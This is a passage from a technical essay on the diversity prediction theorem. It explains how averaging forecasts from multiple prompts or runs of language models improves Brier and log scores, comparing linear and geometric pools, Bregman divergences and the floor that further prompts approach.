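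Romaniega accuses Page of overlooking this. He quotes a lecture in which Page explains the "madness of crowds" by saying that a large collective error requires a large average error and little diversity. Romaniega replies that diversity can also be large, because a large collective error requires only that the average error be much larger than the diversity. In his example, two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. The diversity of their estimates rises from 0.04 to 0.14, yet the squared error of their mean also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056. He adds that the average error is never smaller than the diversity, the same inequality that Krogh and Vedelsby used for active learning, so sufficiently large diversity is a sign of large individual errors.

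The criticism is algebraically correct, and Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets the point right elsewhere. In his book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page warns against choosing the most diverse group, because such a group must have an even higher average error. Krogh and Vedelsby had made a similar qualification, writing that greater ambiguity improves the ensemble "while not increasing individual generalization errors" (errors on new inputs).

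Page's remark in the lecture is closer to the truth for probabilities, because forecasts between 0 and 1 with a mean of m have a diversity of at most m(1 − m), a bound that is not part of the theorem. If an event happens and the mean forecast was 0.1, the loss of the mean is 0.81 and the diversity is at most 0.09, because a mean so close to 0 leaves little room for high forecasts. A terrible score for the mean therefore implies little diversity, and so does an excellent one. If the diversity is 0.2, the mean must lie between about 0.28 and 0.72, which puts its loss between about 0.08 and 0.52. When the prompts in an ensemble disagree widely on a question, their average can therefore score neither very well nor very badly.

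### What the candy-jar experiments tested

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students to guess the number of candies in a jar. The mean guess was 531, and the true number was 636. Another 139 students estimated the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The mean estimate was close for the strip (22.0 cm, against a true length of 22.4 cm) but far off for the book (561 pages, against 784). The abstract reports no significant correlation between diversity and collective error, "in disagreement with the prediction diversity theorem".

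The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any data. The mean guess for the jar was off by 105, a squared error of about 11,000, and the variance of the guesses was about 48,800. The average squared error was therefore about 59,800, and any other figure would have meant a mistake in the calculation. In the body of the paper, Nobre and Fontanari accept that the theorem follows directly from the definitions. They dispute the interpretation that more diversity leads to a smaller collective error.

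They tested that interpretation by drawing 10,000 random groups from the 105 guesses and checking whether the more diverse groups had smaller errors. If the interpretation were right, diversity and error would be clearly negatively correlated, but the correlations were −0.005, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 for groups of 10, 20, 40 and 60. For the paper strip they ranged from 0.28 in the smallest groups to −0.11 in the largest. The theorem doesn't determine these correlations, since they depend on how the average error varies with the diversity. The test is also limited by overlap between the groups. Two random groups of 60 from the same 105 guesses share more than half their members on average, so the 10,000 groups provide far less evidence than 10,000 separate crowds would.

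Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, avoided this problem by using separate forecasts from a long-running survey of professional economists. They studied about 200 forecasts of American GDP at each of three ranges (the current quarter, two quarters ahead and four quarters ahead), with an average of 37 forecasters each. Greater diversity was associated with a larger collective error at every range (rank correlations of 0.31, 0.25 and 0.14). They explain that this is consistent with the theorem because the average error rose along with the diversity.

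A positive correlation between the diversity of forecasts and the error of their mean can arise because some quantities are harder to predict than others, so it doesn't show that disagreement made the economists less accurate. Reia and Fontanari repeated the analysis with simulated forecasters whose errors were independent and centred on the true value, giving them the same diversity as the real forecasters each time. The correlations were even higher, at 0.39, 0.37 and 0.44. When the simulated forecasts were more spread out, the individual errors were larger, and averaging didn't cancel them completely.

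### Encouraging diversity in neural networks

Correlations of this kind don't show what happens when someone deliberately increases the diversity. Machine-learning researchers can test this because they control how the members of an ensemble are trained. Brown and Wyatt (2003), in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods*, identified a group of papers from the preceding decade that had used the identity. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, describe a training objective equal to the average loss minus κ times the diversity, with κ between 0 and 1. When κ is 0, each network learns separately. When κ is 1, the objective equals the loss of the mean, by the identity, so the networks learn as a single unit. Between these values, κ controls how much individual accuracy the training may give up for diversity. They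 also show that the average loss and the diversity share a component, which cancels in the subtraction, so nobody can maximise diversity without affecting the rest of the error.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) reports that training networks together to minimise the loss of their mean generally works worse than training them separately, even though the mean is what people will use. The paper attributes this to an artificial increase in diversity among networks that are actually very similar. The earlier change from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.3 shows how this can happen. Opposite shifts increase diversity without changing the mean, so the joint objective does not penalise them. Performance presumably suffers because shifts that cancel on the training examples fail to cancel on new ones.

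Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these tests in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles to classify images, most with four networks each, and added a term to the training objective that either encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. Discouraging disagreement harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ones did as well as before or better. The patterns were similar for the Brier score.

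Their explanation is that large networks are usually both confident and correct, so making them disagree moves some of them away from the correct answer. Suppose that four networks each give the correct answer a probability of 0.98. Counting only the probability of that answer, their mean has a loss of 0.0004. If three of them move up to 1 and the fourth falls to 0.7, the diversity rises from 0 to 0.017, but the mean falls to 0.925 and its loss rises fourteenfold, to 0.0056. Small networks make more errors and are less confident, so disagreement can help them more. Ideally the training would create disagreement only where the ensemble was going to be wrong, but that would require knowing in advance where the errors are. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions on which it created disagreement would have been correct anyway. When the networks estimated unbounded quantities instead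 of probabilities, even large ones could benefit, because an overestimate by one can offset an underestimate by another.

In another experiment, Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from networks they had not trained to disagree. Some combined different designs, and others combined separately trained networks of a single design. Among ensembles whose members had the same average loss, those with mixed designs were generally more diverse and had a slightly lower ensemble loss. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, which hardly disagreed with one another.

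## Calculating the gain under the log score and other scores

Under the Brier score, the gain from averaging depends only on the forecasts, so anyone who has them can calculate it before learning the outcome. Under the log score, the ordinary mean also improves the score whenever the forecasts differ, but the size of the gain depends on whether the event happens. The geometric pool, a different kind of average, gains the same amount under the log score for both outcomes.

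### The linear pool under the log score

The forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7. If the event happens, their log losses average 0.3993 and the mean forecast's loss is 0.3567, so the gain is about 0.043. If the event does not happen, their losses average 1.4979 and the mean forecast's loss is 1.2040, so the gain is about 0.294, nearly seven times as large.

A formula for the gain follows from the fact that averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which for k numbers is the k-th root of their product. Let m be the mean forecast, g₁ the geometric mean of the forecasts pᵢ, and g₀ the geometric mean of the complements 1 − pᵢ. The average loss is −ln g₁ if the event happens and −ln g₀ if it does not, so the gain from using m is

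ln(m / g₁) if the event happens, and ln((1 − m) / g₀) if it does not.

In the example, g₁ is √0.45 ≈ 0.671 and g₀ is √0.05 ≈ 0.224. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so neither gain can be negative. Wood and colleagues derive the same formula for questions with any number of answers. They avoid calling this gain "diversity" because it depends on which answer is right.

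The two gains differ because the log loss curves more sharply where the forecast gave the outcome a low probability. If the forecasts are close together, the gain is roughly half the curve's second derivative at the mean forecast m, times the variance v of the forecasts. For the Brier score the second derivative is always 2, so the gain is exactly v. For the log score the gain is roughly v/(2m²) if the event happens and v/(2(1 − m)²) if it does not. For forecasts of 0.75 and 0.65, the log score formulas give 0.0026 and 0.0139, close to the exact gains of 0.0026 and 0.0141.

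The log-score gain also has no upper limit. If two prompts produce probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the linear pool gains 2.42 if the event happens and 0.06 if it does not, while its Brier gain is 0.06 in both cases. A large average gain in log score can therefore come from a handful of questions on which one prompt gave a probability near zero to an event that happened. Without an answer key, a researcher can still calculate both possible gains for each question. The average of the smaller gains across all questions is a lower bound on the linear pool's average gain.

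### The geometric pool

The geometric pool, which many papers call the logarithmic pool, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, let g₁ and g₀ be the geometric means for yes and no. The rescaling constant is Z = g₁ + g₀, and the pooled forecast is b = g₁/Z. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, Z is 0.894 and b is 0.75. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives the same b. The two forecasts correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of these odds is 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

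If the event happens, the pool's loss is

−ln b = −ln g₁ + ln Z.

If the event happens, the average loss of the individual forecasts is −ln g₁, so the gain is −ln Z. If it does not happen, the pool's loss is −ln g₀ + ln Z, and the gain is again −ln Z. In the example, the gain is 0.112 either way. The gain can't be negative, because g₁ is at most m and g₀ is at most 1 − m, so their sum, Z, is at most 1.

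The geometric pool's whole gain under the log score comes from rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Some studies of prompt ensembles average the log-probabilities of each answer, which produces the geometric pool only if they then rescale. Without rescaling, the loss on the correct answer is exactly the average of the members' losses.

The gain also measures how much the forecasts disagree. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from b to a forecast p is

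b ln(b/p) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − p)).

This is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from announcing p when the true probability is b. We can average it over the forecasts term by term. The average of ln pᵢ is ln g₁, which equals ln b + ln Z, so the average of ln(b/pᵢ) is −ln Z. The other logarithm also averages −ln Z, and since the weights b and 1 − b add up to 1, the whole expression averages −ln Z too. For the two forecasts, the divergences are 0.092 and 0.131, and their average is the gain of 0.112. The average divergence therefore gives the gain under the log score, as the variance does under the Brier score. Hansen's report *Combining Predictors* (2000) describes an ensemble method that he and Krogh based on this decomposition. Like Krogh and Vedelsby's earlier work on squared error, the method uses unlabelled data to help estimate the ensemble's error.

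*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives two more reasons to use this pool. Of all possible forecasts, it has the smallest average divergence to the experts' forecasts. Also, roughly speaking, pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast first and then pooling. If the evidence is twice as likely when the event will happen as when it won't, it doubles everyone's odds. The odds of 9 and 1 become 18 and 2, which have a geometric mean of 6. Doubling the pool's odds of 3 also gives 6.

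The geometric pool is not always the better choice. A single forecast of 0 makes the pool 0, however high the other forecasts are. Even with moderate forecasts, the geometric pool's gain, though known in advance, may be smaller than the linear pool's. In the example, the geometric pool's loss is 0.288 if the event happens and 1.386 if it does not, compared with 0.357 and 1.204 for the linear pool. The geometric pool has the better expected log score only if the true probability is above about 0.73.

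### Bregman divergences

The decompositions for the Brier and log scores are cases of a general result about Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far one number is from another. Each divergence comes from a smooth, strictly convex curve φ. To find the divergence from x to y, draw the tangent to the curve at y and measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at x:

d(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y).

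A strictly convex curve touches its tangent only once, so the divergence is zero if x equals y and positive otherwise.

The curve φ(x) = x² gives the squared difference. At x = 1, the curve has a height of 1 and its tangent at 0.7 has a height of 0.91. The gap of 0.09 is the Brier loss of a forecast of 0.7 when the event happens. The log score comes from φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. Its tangent at 0.7 has a height of −0.357 at x = 1 and −1.204 at x = 0, so the log loss is 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it doesn't. For values of x between 0 and 1, the same construction gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, points out that this divergence equals the log loss when the outcome is 0 or 1.

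Other smooth, strictly proper scores also have such a curve, which is the negative of the lowest expected loss as a function of the true probability x. For the Brier score the curve is x² − x. This gives the same divergence as x², because adding a straight line to a curve adds the same line to its tangents and so leaves the gap between them unchanged.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asked which distances could take the place of the squared difference in the diversity prediction theorem. In a blog post, *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I*, he shows that they are exactly the Bregman divergences. He credits one half of the result to David Pfau. If a is a forecast and t the truth, then

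d(a, t) = φ(a) − φ(t) − φ′(t)(a − t).

The last term is linear in a, so its average over the forecasts equals its value at their mean, m. The gain therefore comes only from φ(a). It equals the average of φ(aᵢ) minus φ(m), whatever the truth is.

The other half shows that no other distance satisfies the theorem. If a distance does, the average distance from the forecasts to any point t is d(m, t) plus the diversity, which is now the average distance from the forecasts to m. The diversity doesn't involve t, so the average distance is smallest when t is the mean. Pettigrew then applies a 2005 theorem by Banerjee and colleagues, which implies that only Bregman divergences have this property for every set of forecasts.

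### Why the order matters

The theorem does not establish that the arithmetic mean has a predictable gain under every proper score, even though Bregman divergences generate these scores and satisfy the theorem. The theorem uses the divergence from the forecast to the truth, d(a, t), for which the tangent touches the curve at the truth. A proper score uses the divergence from the outcome to the forecast, d(y, p), so the tangent touches the curve at the forecast instead.

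For the log score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a forecast of 0.7 to an outcome of 1 is infinite, because it contains the term 0.3 ln(0.3/0). Pettigrew's version of the theorem is therefore not useful for forecasts of yes-or-no events under this score.

Suppose the true probability is 0.8, which keeps the divergence finite in both orders. Measured from forecast to truth, the forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 have an average divergence of 0.130 and their arithmetic mean has a divergence of 0.028, so the gain is 0.102. Measured from truth to forecast, the two forecasts have an average divergence of 0.119 and their geometric pool has a divergence of 0.007, so the gain is 0.112. Neither gain depends on the true probability, but only the one measured from truth to forecast applies to the log score.

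Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves both versions. When the forecasts are the first argument of the divergence, the central point is their arithmetic mean. When they are the second argument, it is the point where the slope of φ equals the average of its slopes at the forecasts. He uses the second version for prediction errors. The two versions coincide for the Brier score, because (x − y)² is the same in either order. Heskes proves that squared distance, up to a transformation of the scale, is the only symmetric loss with a clean bias-variance decomposition.

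### Finding the pool that matches a score

Writing a proper score as a divergence shows which pool has a predictable gain. The loss of a forecast p when the outcome is y is

d(y, p) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p).

The forecast and the outcome appear together only in the term −yφ′(p). For any pooled forecast b, the gain if the event happens therefore exceeds the gain if it does not by

φ′(b) − (1/k) · Σ φ′(pᵢ).

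The gain is the same for both outcomes exactly when the slope of φ at b equals the average of the slopes at the forecasts. For the Brier score, the slope is 2p, so b must be the arithmetic mean. For the log score, the slope is the log-odds, so b must be the geometric pool. With the linear pool under the log score, the slope at 0.7 is 0.847, while the average slope is 1.099. The difference of −0.251 is also the difference between the two gains, 0.043 and 0.294. The slope at the arithmetic mean equals the average slope for every set of forecasts only if the slope is a linear function of p. Therefore, among smooth, strictly proper scores, only the Brier score and its multiples always give the arithmetic mean the same gain for both outcomes.

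Once the terms in y cancel, the formula for the matched gain has the same value for any y between 0 and 1, including b. At y = b the pool's loss is zero, so the gain equals the average of d(b, pᵢ), which can't be negative. This argument doesn't require the score to be convex in p, so the quasi-arithmetic pooling of *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* also works for the spherical score. Pooling forecasts of 0 and 0.4 this way gains 0.034 under that score whether or not the event happens.

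Wood and colleagues generalise the result beyond probabilities. Given a loss ℓ(y, q) for a prediction q, they define the matching pool q̄ as the value of z that makes the average of ℓ(z, qᵢ) as small as possible. If the loss has a suitable bias-variance decomposition, as every Bregman divergence does, then

ℓ(y, q̄) = (1/k) · Σ ℓ(y, qᵢ) − (1/k) · Σ ℓ(q̄, qᵢ).

The last term is the diversity, and its form depends on the loss. For the Poisson loss, which suits predictions of counts, the matching pool is the geometric mean without rescaling. For example, predictions of 4 and 9 combine into 6. The gain is their arithmetic mean minus their geometric mean, 6.5 − 6 = 0.5, whatever the count turns out to be.

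They then consider training the ensemble repeatedly on different samples of data. Apart from unavoidable noise, its expected loss is the average bias of its members plus their average variance, minus the expected diversity. Bias here is the error of a model's central prediction over many trainings, and variance is the spread around that prediction. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an ensemble of small neural networks was more diverse than one of larger networks, but the larger networks had lower bias and variance, and their ensemble did better.

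Wood and colleagues prove that no rule for combining predictions makes the gain in accuracy independent of the correct answer. Suppose three models vote yes, yes and no. If the ensemble answers yes, its error rate is lower than the members' average by 1/3 when yes is correct and higher by 1/3 when no is correct. If it answers no, its error rate is higher by 2/3 when yes is correct and lower by 2/3 when no is correct.

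### Averaging log-odds under the Brier score

Whether averaging is guaranteed to help thus depends on both the score and the way of averaging. The table gives the gains over the average member for forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Score | Linear pool (0.7) | Geometric pool (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.04 for either outcome | 0.0675 if the event happens, −0.0325 if it does not |
| Log | 0.043 if the event happens, 0.294 if it does not | 0.112 for either outcome |

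Only the geometric pool under the Brier score can do worse than the average member. It moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.75, and if the event does not happen, this increases the Brier penalty by more than averaging reduced it.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, faced this choice of pool when combining a language model's forecasts. His system searches the web in several steps and then submits a probability for a future event. He runs it five times on each question and combines the results, because separate runs find different evidence. He points out that Jensen's inequality does not apply to log-odds averaging under the Brier score, because the Brier loss is not convex in the log-odds.

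The Brier loss is convex in the log-odds only for forecasts below 2/3 when the event does not happen, and only for forecasts above 1/3 when it does. By Murphy's description, the change would occur at 0.5 in both cases. Log-odds averaging is therefore safe under the Brier score if every forecast lies between 1/3 and 2/3, but confident forecasts fall outside that range. The log loss is convex in the log-odds everywhere, which also explains why the geometric pool has a guarantee under that score.

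Murphy compared the two averages on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, using a measure based on the Brier score. The score improved as he took the arithmetic mean of more runs. Averaging log-odds improved it slightly more, but not consistently. He calls his preference for averaging log-odds "empirical, not formal". More generally, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), linear pooling is far more common than logarithmic pooling, even though logarithmic pooling often does better in practice.

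Murphy offers two explanations for the advantage of averaging log-odds. It keeps the forecast further from 0.5 when the runs agree, which helps if they are right. It also limits the damage from failed runs, which his system records as 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails, the arithmetic mean is 0.86 and the log-odds average is 0.91. Neither explanation guarantees a better Brier score, so any improvement from averaging log-odds is an empirical result that depends on the forecasts and the questions.

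## Predicting what more prompts will add

The variance of a set of forecasts gives the Brier gain from averaging them, but the further gain from adding prompts depends on where the new ones come from. If a researcher draws them at random from a large pool of acceptable wordings, the expected loss falls towards a floor, quickly at first and then slowly.

### Drawing prompts at random

Fix a question and its outcome y. Across the pool, the probabilities that the wordings produce have a mean μ and a variance σ². The researcher draws m wordings independently and averages their forecasts to get p̄. Its distance from the outcome splits into two parts:

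p̄ − y = (p̄ − μ) + (μ − y).

When we square this and average over repeated draws, the cross term vanishes as it did for a given set of forecasts, because p̄ equals μ on average. The average of (p̄ − μ)² is the variance of a mean of m independent draws, which is σ²/m. The expected Brier loss is therefore

(μ − y)² + σ²/m.

The floor is (μ − y)², the loss of the pool's long-run mean. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of wordings that give 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, so μ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.065.

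| Prompts drawn | Expected loss if the event happens | Expected loss if it does not | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2250 | 0.4250 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1925 | 0.3925 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1730 | 0.3730 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1665 | 0.3665 | 90% |
| No limit | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 100% |

The last column is 1 − 1/m, so it is the same for every pool. The losses are averages over many draws, and a single draw can have a higher loss. If the two wordings drawn give 0.6 and 0.2 and the event happens, their mean has a loss of 0.36, which is higher than the loss of most single wordings.

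A researcher can estimate σ² without an answer key. Forecasts lie closer to their own mean than to μ, so their diversity is on average only (1 − 1/m)σ². Dividing the sum of squared deviations by m − 1 instead of m corrects for this. The correction is needed only for predicting further gains, since the gain already made is the diversity itself. If 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 are four random draws from a larger pool, the estimate of σ² is 0.087, and adding unlimited further wordings should lower the expected loss by another 0.087/4, or about 0.022.

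### Near-duplicate prompts

Suppose the researcher picks one template at random and writes all m prompts as light paraphrases of it. If that template happens to push the forecast up, it pushes all m forecasts up together, and averaging them doesn't remove the push. The formula then needs a covariance, the average product of two forecasts' deviations from μ. Squaring p̄ − μ gives m² products, divided by m². Of these, m are squares, which average σ², and the other m(m − 1) are products of two different forecasts, which average the covariance c. The expected loss becomes

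(μ − y)² + σ²/m + (1 − 1/m)c.

*Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004), a survey of ways to make ensembles more diverse, calls this the bias-variance-covariance decomposition. In that version, each member can have its own mean and variance, and the formula uses the averages.

For exact copies, c equals σ² and averaging doesn't reduce the variance. Near-duplicates reduce it only a little. If σ² is 0.01 and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, then c is 0.008, and averaging ten prompts reduces the variance to 0.0082. Ten independent prompts would reduce it to 0.001. These ten prompts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand near-duplicates would be equivalent to fewer than 1.25.

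Covariance can also be negative, which speeds up the decline. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) find in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a crowd improves most on its individual members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. Drawing wordings without replacement from a small pool produces negative covariance. If the pool has four wordings and each is used once, their average is exactly μ.

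The covariance c is between forecasts of the same question, over repeated draws of the prompts. Studies often report the correlation of errors across questions instead, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does for three language models. If two models' forecasts vary slightly and independently around 0.5, both have errors near −0.5 when the event happens and near +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors are therefore strongly correlated across questions, even though c is zero on every question. So a high correlation across questions doesn't imply that averaging will fail to reduce the variance.

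### Does every added member help?

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, asked whether an ensemble of K + 1 members always does better than one of K. For convex losses, their argument uses the fact that the mean of K forecasts equals the average of the K means obtained by leaving out one forecast at a time. For example, forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6. Leaving out each in turn gives means of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, which also average 0.6. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full mean is at most the average loss of the three smaller ensembles. If the event happens, the full mean has a Brier score of 0.16, and the smaller ensembles average 0.175. Removing a member at random therefore worsens the score on average in this example, although removing the 0.3 would have improved it.

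To turn this into a statement about growing ensembles, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. All the smaller ensembles then have the same expected loss, so the expected loss never rises when a member joins. They credit this theorem to Marshall and Proschan, who proved a version of it in 1965. Independent draws are exchangeable, as are random paraphrases of one template and any fixed list of prompts in shuffled order. They also give a lower bound on each improvement, which for the Brier score is exact. With a correlation of ρ between members, going from K − 1 members to K lowers the expected loss by

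σ²(1 − ρ) / (K(K − 1)).

With independent prompts, the second therefore removes half of σ², the third removes a sixth and the tenth removes a ninetieth.

Without exchangeability, adding a prompt can worsen the ensemble's expected score. Suppose two prompts are independent draws and a third is a copy of the first. The mean now gives the first prompt twice the weight of the second, so its variance rises from σ²/2 to 5σ²/9.

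Mattei and Garreau informally summarise their results as showing that ensembles get better all the time if and only if the loss is convex. The "only if" means that under a non-convex loss some ensemble gets worse, not that every ensemble does. One example is the earlier pair of forecasts, 0 and 0.4, under the spherical score when the event happens. Averaging the two gives a lower reward than picking one at random gives in expectation.

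For non-convex losses, the long-run effect of adding members depends on the pool's mean, μ. Mattei and Garreau show that if the loss is smooth and the members are independent, then beyond some size the ensemble keeps improving if the loss curves upward at μ and keeps getting worse if it curves downward there. They prove a similar result for classification error under stricter conditions: each added member eventually lowers the expected error if μ is on the correct side of 0.5 and raises it if μ is on the wrong side.

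As a simple example, suppose prompts vote by majority, each answers 0 or 1, and 60% of the pool answers 1. If the event happens, the expected error rate is 0.40 with one prompt, 0.35 with three and 0.32 with five. If it does not happen, the rates are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68. Even numbers of prompts break the pattern because they allow ties. If a tie counts as an error, two prompts have an error rate of 0.64 when the event happens. Condorcet noticed this problem with juries in 1785, and the theorem's conditions exclude it.

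Mattei and Garreau observed both patterns in a neural network that classified 443 images of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. They made its forecasts vary by switching off random parts of the network on each pass. As they averaged more passes, the log loss fell on the images the long-run mean classified correctly and also on those it got wrong. Accuracy rose on the first group, fell on the second and had no clear trend overall. So a log or Brier score that improves steadily as the ensemble grows is not evidence that the long-run forecasts are right.

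### Ten runs of the AIA Forecaster

The same formula applies to repeated runs of one prompt, with runs in place of wordings. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language-model agents each search the news separately and submit a probability. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single randomly chosen forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten had a score of 0.1140. The median and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, scored almost the same as the mean.

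If the runs are independent, these two scores determine the whole curve. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, so that variance averages (0.1182 − 0.1140) × 10/9, or about 0.0047, which is a typical deviation of about 7 percentage points. Subtracting 0.0047 from 0.1182 puts the floor near 0.1135. Five runs should score about 0.1145 and fifty about 0.1136, so going from ten runs to fifty on every question would improve the score by only about 0.0004.

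The variance estimate is uncertain because a second table gives a different score without aggregation, 0.1199, although Alur and colleagues describe it as the same baseline. With that figure, the variance would be 0.0066 and the floor 0.1133. The discrepancy may be due to chance, because the score depends on which run is randomly selected for each question. With a variance of 0.0047, this selection alone would typically shift the score over 498 questions by roughly 0.002, about half the reported gain. Averaging the scores of all ten runs would have given the average member's score exactly. The floor is less sensitive to the selection because it depends mostly on the score of the ten-run mean.

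Alur and colleagues also plot the score against the number of runs, m, on 1,610 questions from prediction markets. The score improves sharply from one run to five and modestly from five to fifteen. This matches the formula, which gives 80% of the possible gain at five runs and 93% at fifteen. They produced the curve by resampling with replacement from a fixed set of 50 forecasts per question, so whatever those forecasts are, the curve must equal the loss of their mean plus their variance divided by m, apart from resampling noise.

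They justify averaging with an inequality, which they attribute to Jensen. In the notation used here, with P for a random forecast, O for the random outcome and E for the average over both on a given question, it is

(E[P] − E[O])² < E[(P − O)²].

The left side compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the event's probability q, but forecasts are scored against individual outcomes. If the forecasts and the outcome are independent given the question, the right side exceeds the left by σ² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) also appears in the proof that the Brier score is proper, where no forecaster can affect it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separates out the same quantity within each group of questions that received the same forecast. For a fair coin and a system that always forecasts 0.5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, even though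 averaging identical forecasts doesn't improve the score.

For a fixed outcome y, the inequality should read

(E[P] − y)² ≤ E[(P − y)²],

where the difference between the two sides is exactly σ². The example that Alur and colleagues give in words does fit this version. They compare a forecast of 50% with an even chance of forecasting 0% or 100%, and the first has the lower expected loss whichever way the event turns out.

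### Bias, information and noise

The floor and the variance describe one question at a time. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasters over many questions with a statistical model, usually called the BIN model after its three components. In this model, a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines whether each event happens, and each forecast comes from a signal that is also normally distributed. Bias is a systematic shift of the signal up or down. Information is the part of the signal's variation that correlates with the hidden quantity, and noise is the part that does not. Someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of events has no bias, noise or information.

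The model grew out of four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which training, teamwork and tracking talented forecasters all improved accuracy. *Bias, Information, Noise* reports that noise reduction played a surprising role in these improvements. A follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

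In 2026, Turtel and colleagues applied the model to the language models they had trained on different scores. They estimated that training on the log score and training on the Brier score each reduced the untrained model's Brier loss by about 10%, with lower bias accounting for about 6 percentage points in both cases. The rest came mostly from lower noise in the log-trained model (2.6 points, against 1.3 from better information) and mostly from better information in the Brier-trained model (3.7 points, against 0.4 from lower noise). These are estimates from a fitted model, but the contrast persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

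A noisier forecaster should gain more from combining its forecasts, and the noisier models that Turtel and colleagues tested did. Taking the median of five answers improved the average Brier score by 0.0026 for the log-trained model, 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0073 for the untrained one. They suggest that a forecaster with low bias and high noise may be attractive when someone can aggregate its forecasts, and a less noisy one when people act on single forecasts.

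However, noise in the BIN model includes errors that σ² does not. Suppose a model's forecast is 10 points too high on one question and 10 points too low on the next under every wording, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. The BIN model counts these errors as noise because they have no consistent direction across questions. But they are the same under every wording, so they are part of the floor that more prompts cannot remove.

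### What the floor measures

Random sampling alone can make the expected loss decline in proportion to 1/m towards a stable floor. Suppose we replace the language model with a program that gives every question a random number between 0 and 1. One such forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.333, the mean of ten has 0.258, and the floor is 0.25. The program has no beliefs about any of the questions, yet its curve is as regular as any that a language model could produce, and its long-run mean is a stable 0.5 on every question.

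The long-run mean can also be far from the truth. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with neural networks that estimate the sine of 2. If the training procedure tends to produce estimates that are too high, averaging more networks moves the result toward a mean that is also too high. Language models have this kind of error too. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models and found that fourteen were consistently optimistic and two consistently pessimistic. This bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* overestimated the chance of events by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average.

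Averaging does not change this bias, because the mean forecast's average signed error equals the average of the members' signed errors. An average error of 12 percentage points adds at least 0.014 to the Brier floor, about three times the variance between runs of the AIA Forecaster. A biased ensemble can still beat its average member. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the participants were individually biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate, but still did better than individuals.

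Combining the same forecasts differently can give a better score than the floor. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts stayed too close to 0.5. When they averaged the log-odds of the ten forecasts and multiplied the result by √3, which moves a forecast of 0.70 to about 0.81, the score on the 498 questions was 0.1085. A plain mean of an unlimited number of runs would have scored about 0.1135.

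The floor also depends on which wordings the researcher includes in the pool. Suppose neutral wordings of a question give 0.8 and sceptical ones give 0.4. A pool with equal numbers of each has a long-run mean of 0.6 and, if the event happens, a floor of 0.16. If three quarters of the wordings are neutral, the mean rises to 0.7 and the floor falls to 0.09. The model is the same in both cases, so the researcher would need a reason to prefer one mix of wordings before treating its mean as the model's credence. Even with a fixed pool, the long-run means for a claim and its negation need not add up to 1.

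## Choosing what to compare the average with

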